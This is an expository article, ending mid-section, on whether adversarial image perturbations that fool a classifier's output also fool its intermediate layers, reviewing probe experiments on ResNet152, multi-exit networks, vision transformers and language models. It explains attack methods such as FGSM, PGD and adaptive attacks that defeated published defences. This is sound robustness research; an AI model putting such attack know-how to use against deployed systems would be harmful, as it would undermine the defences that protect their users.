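# Do adversarial perturbations that fool a network's output also fool its intermediate layers?

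## Adversarial perturbations, layers and how to read a layer's prediction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, where the change is usually too faint for a person to notice. For example, a photograph of a dog still looks like a dog, but the network labels it a car. Researchers first described the effect in neural networks in 2013. A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that one altered image often misleads several networks with different designs and training data.

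A neural network computes its answer in stages, called layers. The definition of an adversarial perturbation concerns only the wrong label that comes out of the last layer, so it leaves open what the earlier layers compute. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, considered an image of a car that an attacker has altered until the network outputs "tortoise". They asked whether the middle layers then carry features of a tortoise (a shell, legs), of a car (wheels, doors), or of something else. They found that most layers kept the original class, and they built a defence on this finding. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then designed an attack specifically for that defence. It cut the defence's accuracy from 62% to 11% on attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small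 photographs in ten classes. The two results are compatible, because the first concerns attacks on the network's output and the second concerns an attack designed to defeat the defence.

### A classifier as a chain of layers

Zhang and colleagues write a network with n layers as

f = g_n ∘ … ∘ g_1

where g_1 takes the image x, g_2 takes the output of g_1, and so on to the end. The shorthand f_i stands for the network up to and including layer i, so f_i(x) is the list of numbers, or activations, that layer i passes on. An intermediate layer is any stage between the input and the final output. ResNet152, the network in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's main experiments, is about 150 layers deep.

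The last layer outputs one raw score, called a logit, for each class. With K classes, the logits are z_1(x) to z_K(x), and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where the sum runs over all K classes.

How close a prediction is to flipping depends on the margin between the correct class y and its strongest rival:

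margin(x) = z_y(x) − max z_j(x), taken over all j ≠ y

The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. If the correct class, "dog", scores 6 and the runner-up, "cat", scores 4, the margin is 2. An attacker has to close that gap by lowering the score for "dog", raising another class's score, or both.

### What a budget of 8/255 allows

Without a limit on the change, the attacker could paste in a picture of a car. Attacks are usually limited by the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. For an image x, a perturbation δ and a budget ε, this means ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, and x + δ must still be a valid image.

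Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The budget does not limit how many values the attacker can change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once.

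Goodfellow and colleagues explained why many small changes can together have a large effect. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, a perturbation δ changes it by w·δ. The most damaging perturbation allowed moves every input by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the n weights have average size m, the score shifts by εmn. With n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96m, or 96 times the effect of moving one average input across its whole range. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less, because its contributions tend to cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a larger ε of 0.25. A network trained on images with random noise of that size still misclassified 86% of adversarial images, compared with 89% for a network trained without noise.

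Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. Their main evidence was that an attack derived from this reasoning works.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

That attack is the fast gradient sign method. It computes the whole perturbation in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

θ stands for the network's weights, which the attacker does not change, and y for the correct label. J is the loss, the error that training minimizes. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓ J gives, for each value in the image, how fast the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each entry of the gradient is positive or negative, and multiplying by ε scales each change to the full budget.

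The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of x, so one large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, each step is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x^(t), y)) )

where x^(t) is the image after t steps, α is the step size and L is again the loss. The projection Π pulls any value that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget.

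Using too few attack steps can make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images with their correct labels (adversarial training). It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% after the one-step attack, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20, with each pixel value changed by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The one-step attack alone would therefore have overstated the network's robustness by about ten percentage points. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that other attacks relying on gradients alone would do little better, though the experiment cannot rule out a rare, much worse perturbation that PGD misses.

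Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are harder, but they let an experimenter track both the original class, which should fade through the layers, and the target class, which should appear.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's design and weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks these, and either queries the network and observes its scores or builds the perturbation on another network and hopes that it transfers. Transfer is often partial. When Mądry and colleagues computed the 7-step attack on an independently trained copy of their network, the original still classified 64.2% of the images correctly, compared with 50.0% under direct attack. When the copy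 had been trained only on ordinary images, the original's accuracy was 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

### Reading a prediction from an intermediate layer

Only a network's last layer outputs class scores (logits). To get a prediction from an earlier layer, researchers attach a layer head, a small classifier that maps that layer's activations to logits. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016) proposed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. Researchers keep the trained network's weights fixed, run training images through it and record the activations h at the chosen layer. They then fit a matrix W and a vector b so that softmax(Wh + b) gives the correct label as high a probability as possible.

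Fort and Lakshminarayanan did this for the layers of a ResNet152 that they had adapted to CIFAR-10, training a single linear map per layer for one pass through the training data. Each image then yields one prediction per layer. If h_i now denotes the head at layer i, its logits h_i(f_i(x)) have their own top class and margin.

Predictions read from later layers are much more accurate than those read from early ones. Alain and Bengio probed a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The probe's error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. An early head may therefore be wrong about an attacked image for reasons unrelated to the attack, so its accuracy on attacked images is best compared with its accuracy on clean ones.

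An accurate probe shows that the correct class is decodable, meaning that a linear map can recover it from the activations. It does not show that the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this gap to the procedure, since the network and the probe are trained separately and the network's original task plays no role once the activations are recorded. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% through the layers of a small, untrained digit classifier. A probe could recover the digit's identity even though the network, with its random weights, could not have been using it.

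Training does not remove the problem. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy found that language networks encode properties incidentally, and that probes recovered a property well above chance even when it was random noise with respect to the task. Experiments that intervene on the activations have had mixed results. In one that Belinkov describes, erasing a property that probes could read well did not necessarily hurt the network much. In another, adjusting activations with a probe's gradients improved the network's grammar on examples chosen to test it. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that even the erasure result is ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere. They also warn that a probe's failure does not show the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple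 to extract it.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan write that when a dog image is perturbed so that the network classifies it as a car, the intermediate representations "still see a dog". Their measurement supports the narrower claim that a linear map fitted to clean images still outputs "dog" from those representations. It doesn't show whether the later layers use that information. This caveat matters much less for a defence. Once an engineer adds the heads to the classifier, their predictions contribute to its output, so it is enough that the information is present. Barez and colleagues make the same allowance for probes used as detectors. However, an attacker can then study and attack the heads as well.

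### Testing a defence

The standard score is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly after a given attack within a given budget. An attack can miss adversarial perturbations that exist, so this score is an upper limit on the model's real robustness, and a better attack can lower it.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks that needs no tuning, to make scores comparable. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which stays informative when a network is so confident that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Such rounding is a form of gradient masking, which makes a defence look strong by hiding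 the direction in which the attacker should search. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random using only the model's scores. An image counts as lost if any of the four succeeds.

The variety of attacks matters because a model can resist one and fail against another. In Croce and Hein's tests, one defended CIFAR-10 model had 89% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0% under the logit-ratio attack. Across 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original publication for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made the suite the basis of a public leaderboard, which is now the usual standard for comparing robustness.

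*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 is too large, because even simple detection algorithms catch nearly all of AutoAttack's changes at that size. This objection is fair for systems that can reject a suspicious image, but detection does little to help a classifier that has to label every image it receives.

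A more serious limitation is that a fixed suite of attacks cannot be tailored to a new defence. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test. A stronger test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues used known techniques to circumvent all thirteen published defences they examined. Most of these had already faced some form of adaptive test. One defence set all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, which made its output jump erratically and its gradients useless. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoothed gradient from 20,000 small random changes to the input and used it to reduce accuracy from 50% to 0.16%. Another defence combined four loss terms per class, but only one had much influence on the result. Attacking that term, and matching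 the class scores of clean images to evade a detector, reduced accuracy to 1%. No single recipe would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of test cannot be automated.

### Accidental and deliberate failure

To test whether an attack on the output also fools layer i, the experimenter picks δ to raise the loss at the last layer, then checks whether h_i(f_i(x + δ)) still ranks the correct class first. This is a test of transfer because δ is not optimised against head i, much like Mądry and colleagues' attacks from one copy of a network to another. The comparison is imperfect because the output also depends on the layers that head i uses.

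Whether an attacker could deliberately fool all the heads is a separate question. It depends on whether any δ within the budget makes every h_i(f_i(x + δ)) wrong, or enough of them wrong to swing a combined vote. If no such δ exists, an attack on the output cannot fool all the heads either. But every intermediate head may stay correct under an attack aimed at the last layer while another perturbation, just as small, fools them all.

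## What an attack on one layer does to the others

In August 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan published two experiments on how far the damage from an attack spreads through a network. Both used a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet, with linear probes for the ten CIFAR-10 classes along its depth, and limited perturbations to 8/255. They attacked the network's final output in the first experiment and a single probe in the second, varying which probe they attacked. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) had already argued in *FACM* that intermediate layers keep features of the original class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan added a comparison between attacks on different layers.

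### Attacks on the final output

In the first experiment, Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran 128 targeted attacks on the final answer. For every probe along the network, they recorded its accuracy on clean and attacked images, and the average probability it gave to the true class and to the attacker's target class.

Accuracy rises from layer to layer on clean images. On attacked images, it stays close to the clean curve for most of the network's depth, then falls steeply in the last layers. The target class's probability rises only in those last layers.

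The probes' probabilities help distinguish two effects of an attack that accuracy alone can't separate. If the attack has blurred the image's features, a probe's probability spreads over many wrong classes. A rise in the probability of the attacker's target class would mean that the activations have become more like those the probe classifies as that class. In the example of a car image altered to be classified as a tortoise, the middle layers show little of either effect. Their probes still mostly output "car", and the probability of "tortoise" barely rises until the end of the network.

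Both sets of curves are averages over a small sample. If a probe classifies 80% of 128 images correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, which is small enough to establish a large gap between the middle and last layers but too large to rank neighbouring layers. An average can also hide a minority of images for which probes predict the target class at much earlier layers.

### Attacks on one probe at a time

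In the second experiment, with 512 attacks, the attacker tried to fool the probe at a chosen layer α. Written as an untargeted attack, the perturbation is

δ_α = the δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε that maximizes L( h_α(f_α(x + δ)), y )

where f_α is the network up to layer α, h_α is the head there and L is the loss. Fort and Lakshminarayanan then fed the same attacked image through the whole network and measured the accuracy of the probe at every other layer β:

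A(α, β) = the share of images for which h_β(f_β(x + δ_α)) still ranks y first

The caption lists results for five attacked layers (α = 0, 10, 27, 43 and 53), although the paper's text mentions six. The numbers count the points where activations were read, so 53 is near the output even though the network is about 150 layers deep.

Each attack reduces accuracy to zero at the layer it targets. Attacks on early probes mainly harm early probes, attacks on middle probes mainly harm middle ones, and attacks near the output mainly harm late ones, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe as a rough three-way split. They use the term "adversarial layer de-correlation" (also written "layer decorrelation") to mean that an attack on one layer's prediction leaves the predictions of distant layers mostly correct.

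The attacks on early layers also show that an attack can fool a layer's probe without removing the correct class from the layer's activations. Under the attack on layer 10, the probe at layer 10 gets every image wrong, while probes much further on get most of them right. The later layers compute everything from the activations at layer 10 (assuming that the probe reads the full output of a block, including the skip connection that carries activations around it). For the images that later probes get right, the correct class must therefore still be recoverable from the layer 10 activations, just not by the linear probe that the attacker targeted.

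An attack on the output has the opposite effect. A linear map can still recover the right class from the middle layers' activations, but the last layers turn those activations into the wrong answer.

### Reading the grid of attacked and read-out layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also attacked the layers more exhaustively and arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each attacked layer and a column for each layer whose prediction they read. A row shows which layers' predictions one attack affects, and a column shows which attacks a given layer's prediction is vulnerable to. On the diagonal, the attacked layer is also the one whose prediction is read. The row for the last layer corresponds to the ordinary attack on the output.

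Damage would appear in every cell if all layers shared the same weaknesses, and only on the diagonal if they shared none. If nearby layers shared more weaknesses than distant ones, the damage would form a band along the diagonal. If the layers fell into three groups, with weaknesses shared only within each group, it would form three separate blocks.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan published their grid as a picture. *NEO-KD* (2023), a study of multi-exit networks, includes an earlier grid with printed numbers. These networks have several built-in classifiers, called exits, so they can answer early when computing time is short. An exit is a layer head, but it is trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Fort and Lakshminarayanan added their probes to a frozen network.

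The adversarially trained network in *NEO-KD* has seven exits and classifies CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attack on each exit was 50-step PGD within 8/255. The test used only images that all seven exits classified correctly before the attack, so weak early exits do not distort the comparison. The table below gives the percentage of these images that each exit misclassified under attack.

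| Attacked exit | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Exit 6 | Exit 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 34 | 79 | 25 | 22 | 18 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 31 | 74 | 31 | 26 | 21 | 21 |
| 4 | 27 | 28 | 32 | 73 | 30 | 25 | 23 |
| 5 | 23 | 23 | 27 | 29 | 75 | 28 | 28 |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 20 | 23 | 28 | 77 | 42 |
| 7 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 21 | 36 | 80 |

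On average, an attack succeeds on 77% of images at the exit it targets, 31% at an adjacent exit and 21% at an exit three places away. Between the first and last exits, the rate is 15%. Success falls with distance, as in the ResNet152, but gradually. The exits show no sign of forming three blocks, although attacks transfer more between exits 6 and 7 than between any other pair.

The grid is also asymmetrical, so distance alone does not determine how well an attack transfers. An attack on exit 4 fools exit 1 on 27% of images, while the reverse attack succeeds on only 18%. Later in the network, the attack on the earlier exit transfers better. An attack on exit 5 fools exit 7 on 28% of images, and the reverse attack succeeds on 21%.

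*NEO-KD* presents these numbers as a problem because an attack on any one exit lowers the accuracy of all the others, while Fort and Lakshminarayanan present a similar pattern as an opportunity. They differ mostly in what they compare the damage with. A transfer rate of 15% is low compared with a direct success rate of 77%, but high for images that every exit had classified correctly.

The same study shows that attacks transfer more between exits when the exits are trained to give similar answers. Self-distillation, a common way to improve multi-exit networks, trains every earlier exit to imitate the last one. It raised the average transfer between different exits from 24% to 33%, and the transfer from exit 6 to exit 7 from 42% to 63%. Stronger attacks cannot explain the increase, because the average success rate of direct attacks fell slightly, from 77% to 75%.

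The grid in *NEO-KD* and the ResNet152 results differ in network design, dataset, adversarial training and joint training of the exits, and any or all of these could explain why the grid looks smoother. Still, the comparison suggests that layer decorrelation varies in degree, and that its strength in one frozen ResNet is a poor guide to its strength elsewhere.

### How far the ResNet result reaches

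The ResNet152 curves are harder to interpret in the early layers, where the probes are less accurate even on clean images. If an early probe falls from 40% to 36% under attack and a late one falls from 95% to 85%, the early probe loses fewer points, but each loses about a tenth of its correct answers. A flat curve in the first few layers may therefore mean only that the probes had little accuracy to lose. The middle layers provide better evidence, because their probes are more accurate on clean images and keep most of that accuracy under attack. Using only images that every head classifies correctly, as *NEO-KD* does, removes this problem but excludes the harder images.

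Fort and Lakshminarayanan report accuracies by layer, not the correlation that the name "decorrelation" suggests. Measuring correlation would require checking whether the heads fail on the same images. This is impossible at the attacked layer, because every prediction there is wrong and a quantity that never varies has no correlation with anything. It is possible between the other heads, and the result matters for any scheme that combines them. If three heads are each right on 80% of attacked images and fail on the same ones, a majority vote is also right on 80%. If they fail independently, the vote is right on about 90%, and if no two of them ever fail on the same image, it is always right. The accuracies by layer are the same in all three cases. Elsewhere in the paper, Fort and Lakshminarayanan more carefully describe the layers' errors as "only partially correlated".

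The attack itself is also uncertain, because their account of the layer experiments gives the budget and the number of attacks but not the algorithm or the number of steps. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) suggests that such details can affect the results. The study used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a small set of active features. It counted the active features for attacked and clean images in a ResNet18, a much shallower network of the same family.

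Under PGD, the count was 1.1 to 1.3 times the clean level in the early layers, 1.2 to 1.4 times in the next groups of layers, and 2.8 times in the last group. This agrees with Fort and Lakshminarayanan's finding that an attack on the output has most of its effect in the last layers. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method, by contrast, the count started at 1.3 times the clean level, stayed similar through the middle layers, and fell to 1.02 times in the last group.

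These counts cannot replace probe accuracies, because an extra active feature is not the same as a wrong prediction. But they are a reason for caution when comparing layer profiles made with different attacks. For instance, Jabary (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, used the one-step method to attack single layers of a ResNet built to Fort and Lakshminarayanan's design.

A mismatch in training data may also matter. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained only the heads on CIFAR-10, while the ResNet152 underneath had been trained on ImageNet. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) examined this kind of mismatch by fitting linear probes throughout pretrained vision transformers, without adversarial attacks. When the new images differed from the training data, the final layers became less useful, while intermediate layers held up better. In the ResNet152, the last layers were the most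 accurate on clean images, so the mismatch had not visibly harmed them, but it could still have made them easier to attack. Repeating both experiments on a network trained on CIFAR-10 from the start would show whether it did.

The most important limitation is that each of these attacks targeted a single head, so the results cover only unintended damage to the others.

### Vision transformers

A ResNet processes an image by convolution, which applies the same small filters at every position. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a vector, called a token. Its layers pass information between tokens using attention. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and the classifier usually takes that token's final state as input.

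Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, followed attacks through the 12 layers of ViT-B, a vision transformer. They took five images from each of 100 ImageNet classes and altered each image until its final class token resembled that of an image from another class. They then compared the class tokens of each clean image and its altered version at every layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

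The network's representations of the clean and altered images were nearly the same in layers 0 to 2 and drifted apart gradually in layers 3 to 8. Their similarity dropped sharply in layers 9 to 11, where the altered image's representation moved towards the target. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found the same pattern for attacks on the output in a very different kind of network.

However, Islam and colleagues draw almost the opposite lesson from it. They argue that the changes that cause the error are already present in a hidden form in the early layers, and that the later layers amplify them. The network's structure supports this, because if the early activations of the clean and altered images were identical, every later layer and the final answer would be identical too. The wrong answer must therefore start from a small early difference. A probe can still read the right class at layer 2 because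 it responds to that difference differently than the remaining nine layers do.

High cosine similarity also allows larger changes than it seems to. For two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c, the difference between them, relative to that length, is

‖Δh‖ / ‖h‖ = √(2 − 2c)

A vector can change by about 32% of its length and still have a similarity of 0.95 to the original, or by 63% and have a similarity of 0.8. Islam and colleagues report that in layers 0 to 2, between 80% and 100% of the patch tokens had similarities from 0.8 to 1, so some of those tokens may have changed a good deal.

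Whether a change Δh in a layer's activations fools a linear head depends on its direction. The change shifts the head's margin between the true class y and a rival j by (w_y − w_j)·Δh, where w_y and w_j are the head's weights for the two classes. A small change along w_y − w_j can therefore flip the prediction, but a change at right angles to it leaves the margin the same even if the change is large. This is why we cannot tell from cosine similarities what probes on the same layers would have predicted.

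Islam and colleagues also ranked the neurons in each layer by importance, multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient, and counted those that ranked near the top only for the altered image. These neurons were rare in the early layers but made up 30% to 40% of the top group in the middle layers and 60% to 70% in the late ones, before their share fell sharply at the very end. The outputs of the residual connections, which add each layer's input back to its result, stayed closer to their values for the clean image even late in the network. Islam and colleagues suggest that these connections preserve some of the original information, which would help explain why a probe could still find the original class.

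They also tested their view with a defence that scales down the neurons that matter only for altered images, mainly in the earlier layers. It reached 77.8% accuracy on attacked images, which supports the claim that the early changes drive the late ones. However, the defence finds these neurons by comparing clean images with attacked versions of them, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who can adapt.

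The best transformer evidence on attacks aimed at layers other than the last comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) distorted the features at a chosen layer, then tested how well classifiers that always read the last layer could label or segment the image. Attacks on the last layer did the most harm, as layer decorrelation would predict. But attacks on the middle layers did less harm than attacks on early layers, which are further from the output. The paper does not explain this result, which contradicts any simple rule that transfer falls with distance.

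The comparison with the ResNet152 is loose, because the attack distorted features in general and did not try to change a head's answer. It may have pushed the middle features in directions that the later layers ignore. The perturbations were also smaller overall. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 out of 255 per value, while an attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a ratio of about 30 decibels.

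Fort and Lakshminarayanan also provide indirect evidence on transformers. They attached linear heads to every layer of a ViT-B/16 and a ResNet152, trained them on CIFAR-10, and attacked the combined prediction. When they combined the heads with their CrossMax rule, some accuracy remained at a budget of 5/255. Accuracy fell to zero at around 3/255 when they used only the last layer or a plain average of the heads' logits. If all the layers had failed on the same images in the same way, combining them should have helped little. But the combining rule may also have made the attacker's search harder, so this is weaker evidence than a full grid, which none of these studies provides for a vision transformer.

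Adversarial training may change where in a transformer the important differences arise. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) examined FARE, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned to resist attacks. The study estimated each first-layer attention head's contribution to robustness by averaging the head's effect over different combinations of heads. (An attention head is a unit that decides which patches to combine, and is unrelated to a layer head.) The most helpful heads concentrated on blank white regions of the image, and the few that followed its content more closely slightly reduced robustness. So in this model the first layer already helps resist attacks. An ordinary network such as Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ResNet152 has not been trained to do this in its early layers, so its layer profile may not carry over to networks that have.

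### Language models

A word can't be changed by 3% the way a pixel's brightness can, so the closest measurements in language models use small changes of wording that keep the meaning. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) took 677 school mathematics problems and either replaced the characters' names or changed how the numbers were written, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". Mistral-7B solved the original but failed the reworded version for 45% of the problems, Llama-3-8B for 34% and Qwen2.5-7B for 29%.

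To look inside the models, Han and colleagues used the logit lens. It takes the activations h at layer l and applies the matrix W that the model normally uses only at its last layer to score possible next tokens (words or parts of words):

p_l = softmax(W h_l)

This works like a layer head that needs no training. When rewording a problem flipped the answer, the original and reworded versions first led to different top tokens, on average, at layer 9.1 of 32 in Mistral (about 28% of the way through), 13.0 of 32 in Llama (41%) and 17.2 of 28 in Qwen (61%). In the ResNet152, by contrast, the attacker's class became visible only in the last few layers.

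Early divergence is a poor predictor of a flip, so this result is only weak evidence that the pattern reverses. Problems that did not flip also diverged, only about two layers later (at layers 11.6, 14.7 and 19.5). Han and colleagues tested how well the first divergent layer predicts a flip, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.58 for Mistral, 0.54 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen. Part of the early disagreement may also come from the logit lens, because the matrix W fits the activations of the last layer and may translate those of earlier layers badly.

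The size of the divergence is more informative. In Mistral, the two sets of token probabilities differed about 1.7 times as much for flipped problems as for stable ones at layer 4, and 9.9 times as much at the last layer. When the answer flips, small differences grow on the way to the output, much as they do in ViT-B.

Han and colleagues also tested cause more directly. For 60 flipped problems per model, they ran the model on the reworded text but replaced the activations at the altered words, one layer at a time, with those from the original text. This restored the correct answer for 43 of the 60 problems in Llama, 3 in Mistral and none in Qwen. The three models are similar in size but differ widely in whether repairing a single layer is enough, so it is risky to generalize about layers from any one of them.

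These results are only indirect evidence about layer decorrelation. Han and colleagues compared the top tokens of two texts and did not test whether an intermediate layer still held the right answer to the reworded problem. The rewordings also were not chosen to maximize error, as an attacker's would be. A test closer to the image experiments would optimize a change to the text to fool one layer's prediction, then read the other layers with trained probes.

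## Why layers of one network might disagree

Attacks on the ResNet152's final output left most intermediate heads correct, and attacks on an early head left most later heads correct. An explanation of layer decorrelation has to account for both results. The second is harder to explain because the later layers compute everything from activations that the attack has already disturbed. Researchers have proposed several mutually compatible causes but have tested few of them in isolation.

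### Different features at different depths

Fort and Lakshminarayanan start from earlier work on feature visualization, which searches for images that strongly activate a chosen part of a network. In that work, the first layers respond to edges, later layers to textures and simple patterns, and the last layers to whole objects and their parts.

If networks build up their answers this way, an attack can mimic a class late in the network without mimicking its parts earlier on. Suppose a late layer computes how strongly an image resembles a tortoise by adding up hundreds of middle-layer features. Starting from an image of a car, an attacker can raise the total a lot by shifting each feature slightly, so that each stays close to its original value. A head on the middle layer weights the same features differently and may still output "car".

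This predicts that the target class's probability should rise only near the end of the network, as it did in the ResNet152, but several of the other causes predict the same late rise. A sharper test would vary the target class. Cats share more features with dogs, such as fur, than with trucks. If the hierarchy of features matters, an attack that changes the output from cat to dog should become visible at a different depth from one that changes it from cat to truck. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report only averages over all targets.

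The hierarchy could also explain why later heads still classify correctly after an attack on an early one. An early head has to classify images from simple cues, such as a blue background that suggests a ship. An attacker can change those cues without affecting a later head that relies on shape. This explanation holds only if the layers in between discard the altered cues, and accuracies alone can't show whether they do.

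### Perturbations that grow with depth

A perturbation may be too small to fool the early heads but grow on its way through the network. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) gives the limit for a single layer of a simple network:

‖δ_l‖₂ ≤ σ_max(W_l) · ‖δ_(l−1)‖₂

Here δ_l is the change in the activations at layer l, ‖·‖₂ is the ordinary length of a vector, and W_l is the layer's weight matrix. The largest singular value, σ_max(W_l), is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. If this value is above 1, the layer can enlarge the change, and if it is below 1, the layer always shrinks it.

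*DeepDefense* (2025) multiplies the gains of the layers to get such a limit for the whole network, so a change can grow exponentially with depth. For example, a gain of 1.1 per layer would make a change 2.6 times as large after 10 layers and 117 times as large after 50. A gain of 0.9 would shrink it to 0.5% of its size after 50 layers.

These are upper limits because a layer stretches a change by the full σ_max only if the change points in the direction that the layer's matrix stretches most. Random noise mostly points in other directions, but an attacker can search for a perturbation that lines up with the most-stretched direction in layer after layer.

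Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, measured the growth directly and called it "error amplification". For a clean image x and an altered version x′, they computed the relative change at each layer:

E_l = ‖f_l(x′) − f_l(x)‖₁ / ‖f_l(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. Dividing by the size of the clean activations matters because these also vary from layer to layer. Liao and colleagues averaged E_l over 30 attacked images in Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. At the top layer, the change was much larger for attacked images than for images with Gaussian noise.

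They made this measurement to find out why a denoiser had failed. They had trained it to restore the pixels of the clean image, and at 16/255 it cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining error grew through the layers and was almost as large at the top as it was without the denoiser. A second denoiser, trained to restore the clean image's logits, raised accuracy to 69.2%, even though its images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. The attacks were not designed to get past either denoiser, so these results are weak evidence about security, but they show that a perturbation's effect at the top depends much more on its direction than on its size in pixels.

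Newer measurements suggest that the growth is uneven. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, compared clean and altered images in two ResNets and two VGG networks (an older convolutional design) on three datasets. They divided each network into seven or eight steps and computed

d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖₂² / D_k and A_k ≈ d_(k+1) / d_k

where z_k is the list of activations after step k and D_k is its length. A_k is therefore the growth in the mean squared change from one stage to the next. For each step, they set a limit from harmless changes, namely random crops, flips and noise. Only 3.6% of harmlessly altered images exceeded the limit at any step, compared with 87.5% of attacked images.

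On average, the largest A_k made up 70% of the sum of all the A_k. Each would make up 12% to 14% if growth were equal at every step, so a constant gain per layer describes these networks poorly. The table gives the largest step's share, in percent, for each network and dataset.

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 | VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 76 | 67 | 63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60 | 51 | 80 | 78 |
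| ImageNet | 76 | 71 | 53 | 78 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest growth usually came at the last step, where the network turns its final features into logits. On CIFAR-100 and in the ImageNet ResNets, it came at the last group of convolutional layers, but in the ImageNet VGGs it came in the first group of layers. These locations are less certain than the comparison with harmless changes because Yun and colleagues, unlike Liao and colleagues, did not divide by the size of the clean activations. A step that enlarges all activations therefore also looks as if it enlarges the perturbation.

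The growth of a perturbation from layer to layer explains well why early heads survive an attack on the output, since the change is still small when it reaches them. But growth alone predicts that a change large enough to flip an early head will also flip the later heads, which mostly didn't happen in the ResNet152. The later layers must shrink or be insensitive to the change that fooled the early head while enlarging the one produced by an attack on the output, so the explanation must also involve the direction of the change.

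### An attack with a single target

An ordinary attack maximizes only the loss at the output. Some perturbations that fool the output may also fool a given head, but the attack doesn't select for them.

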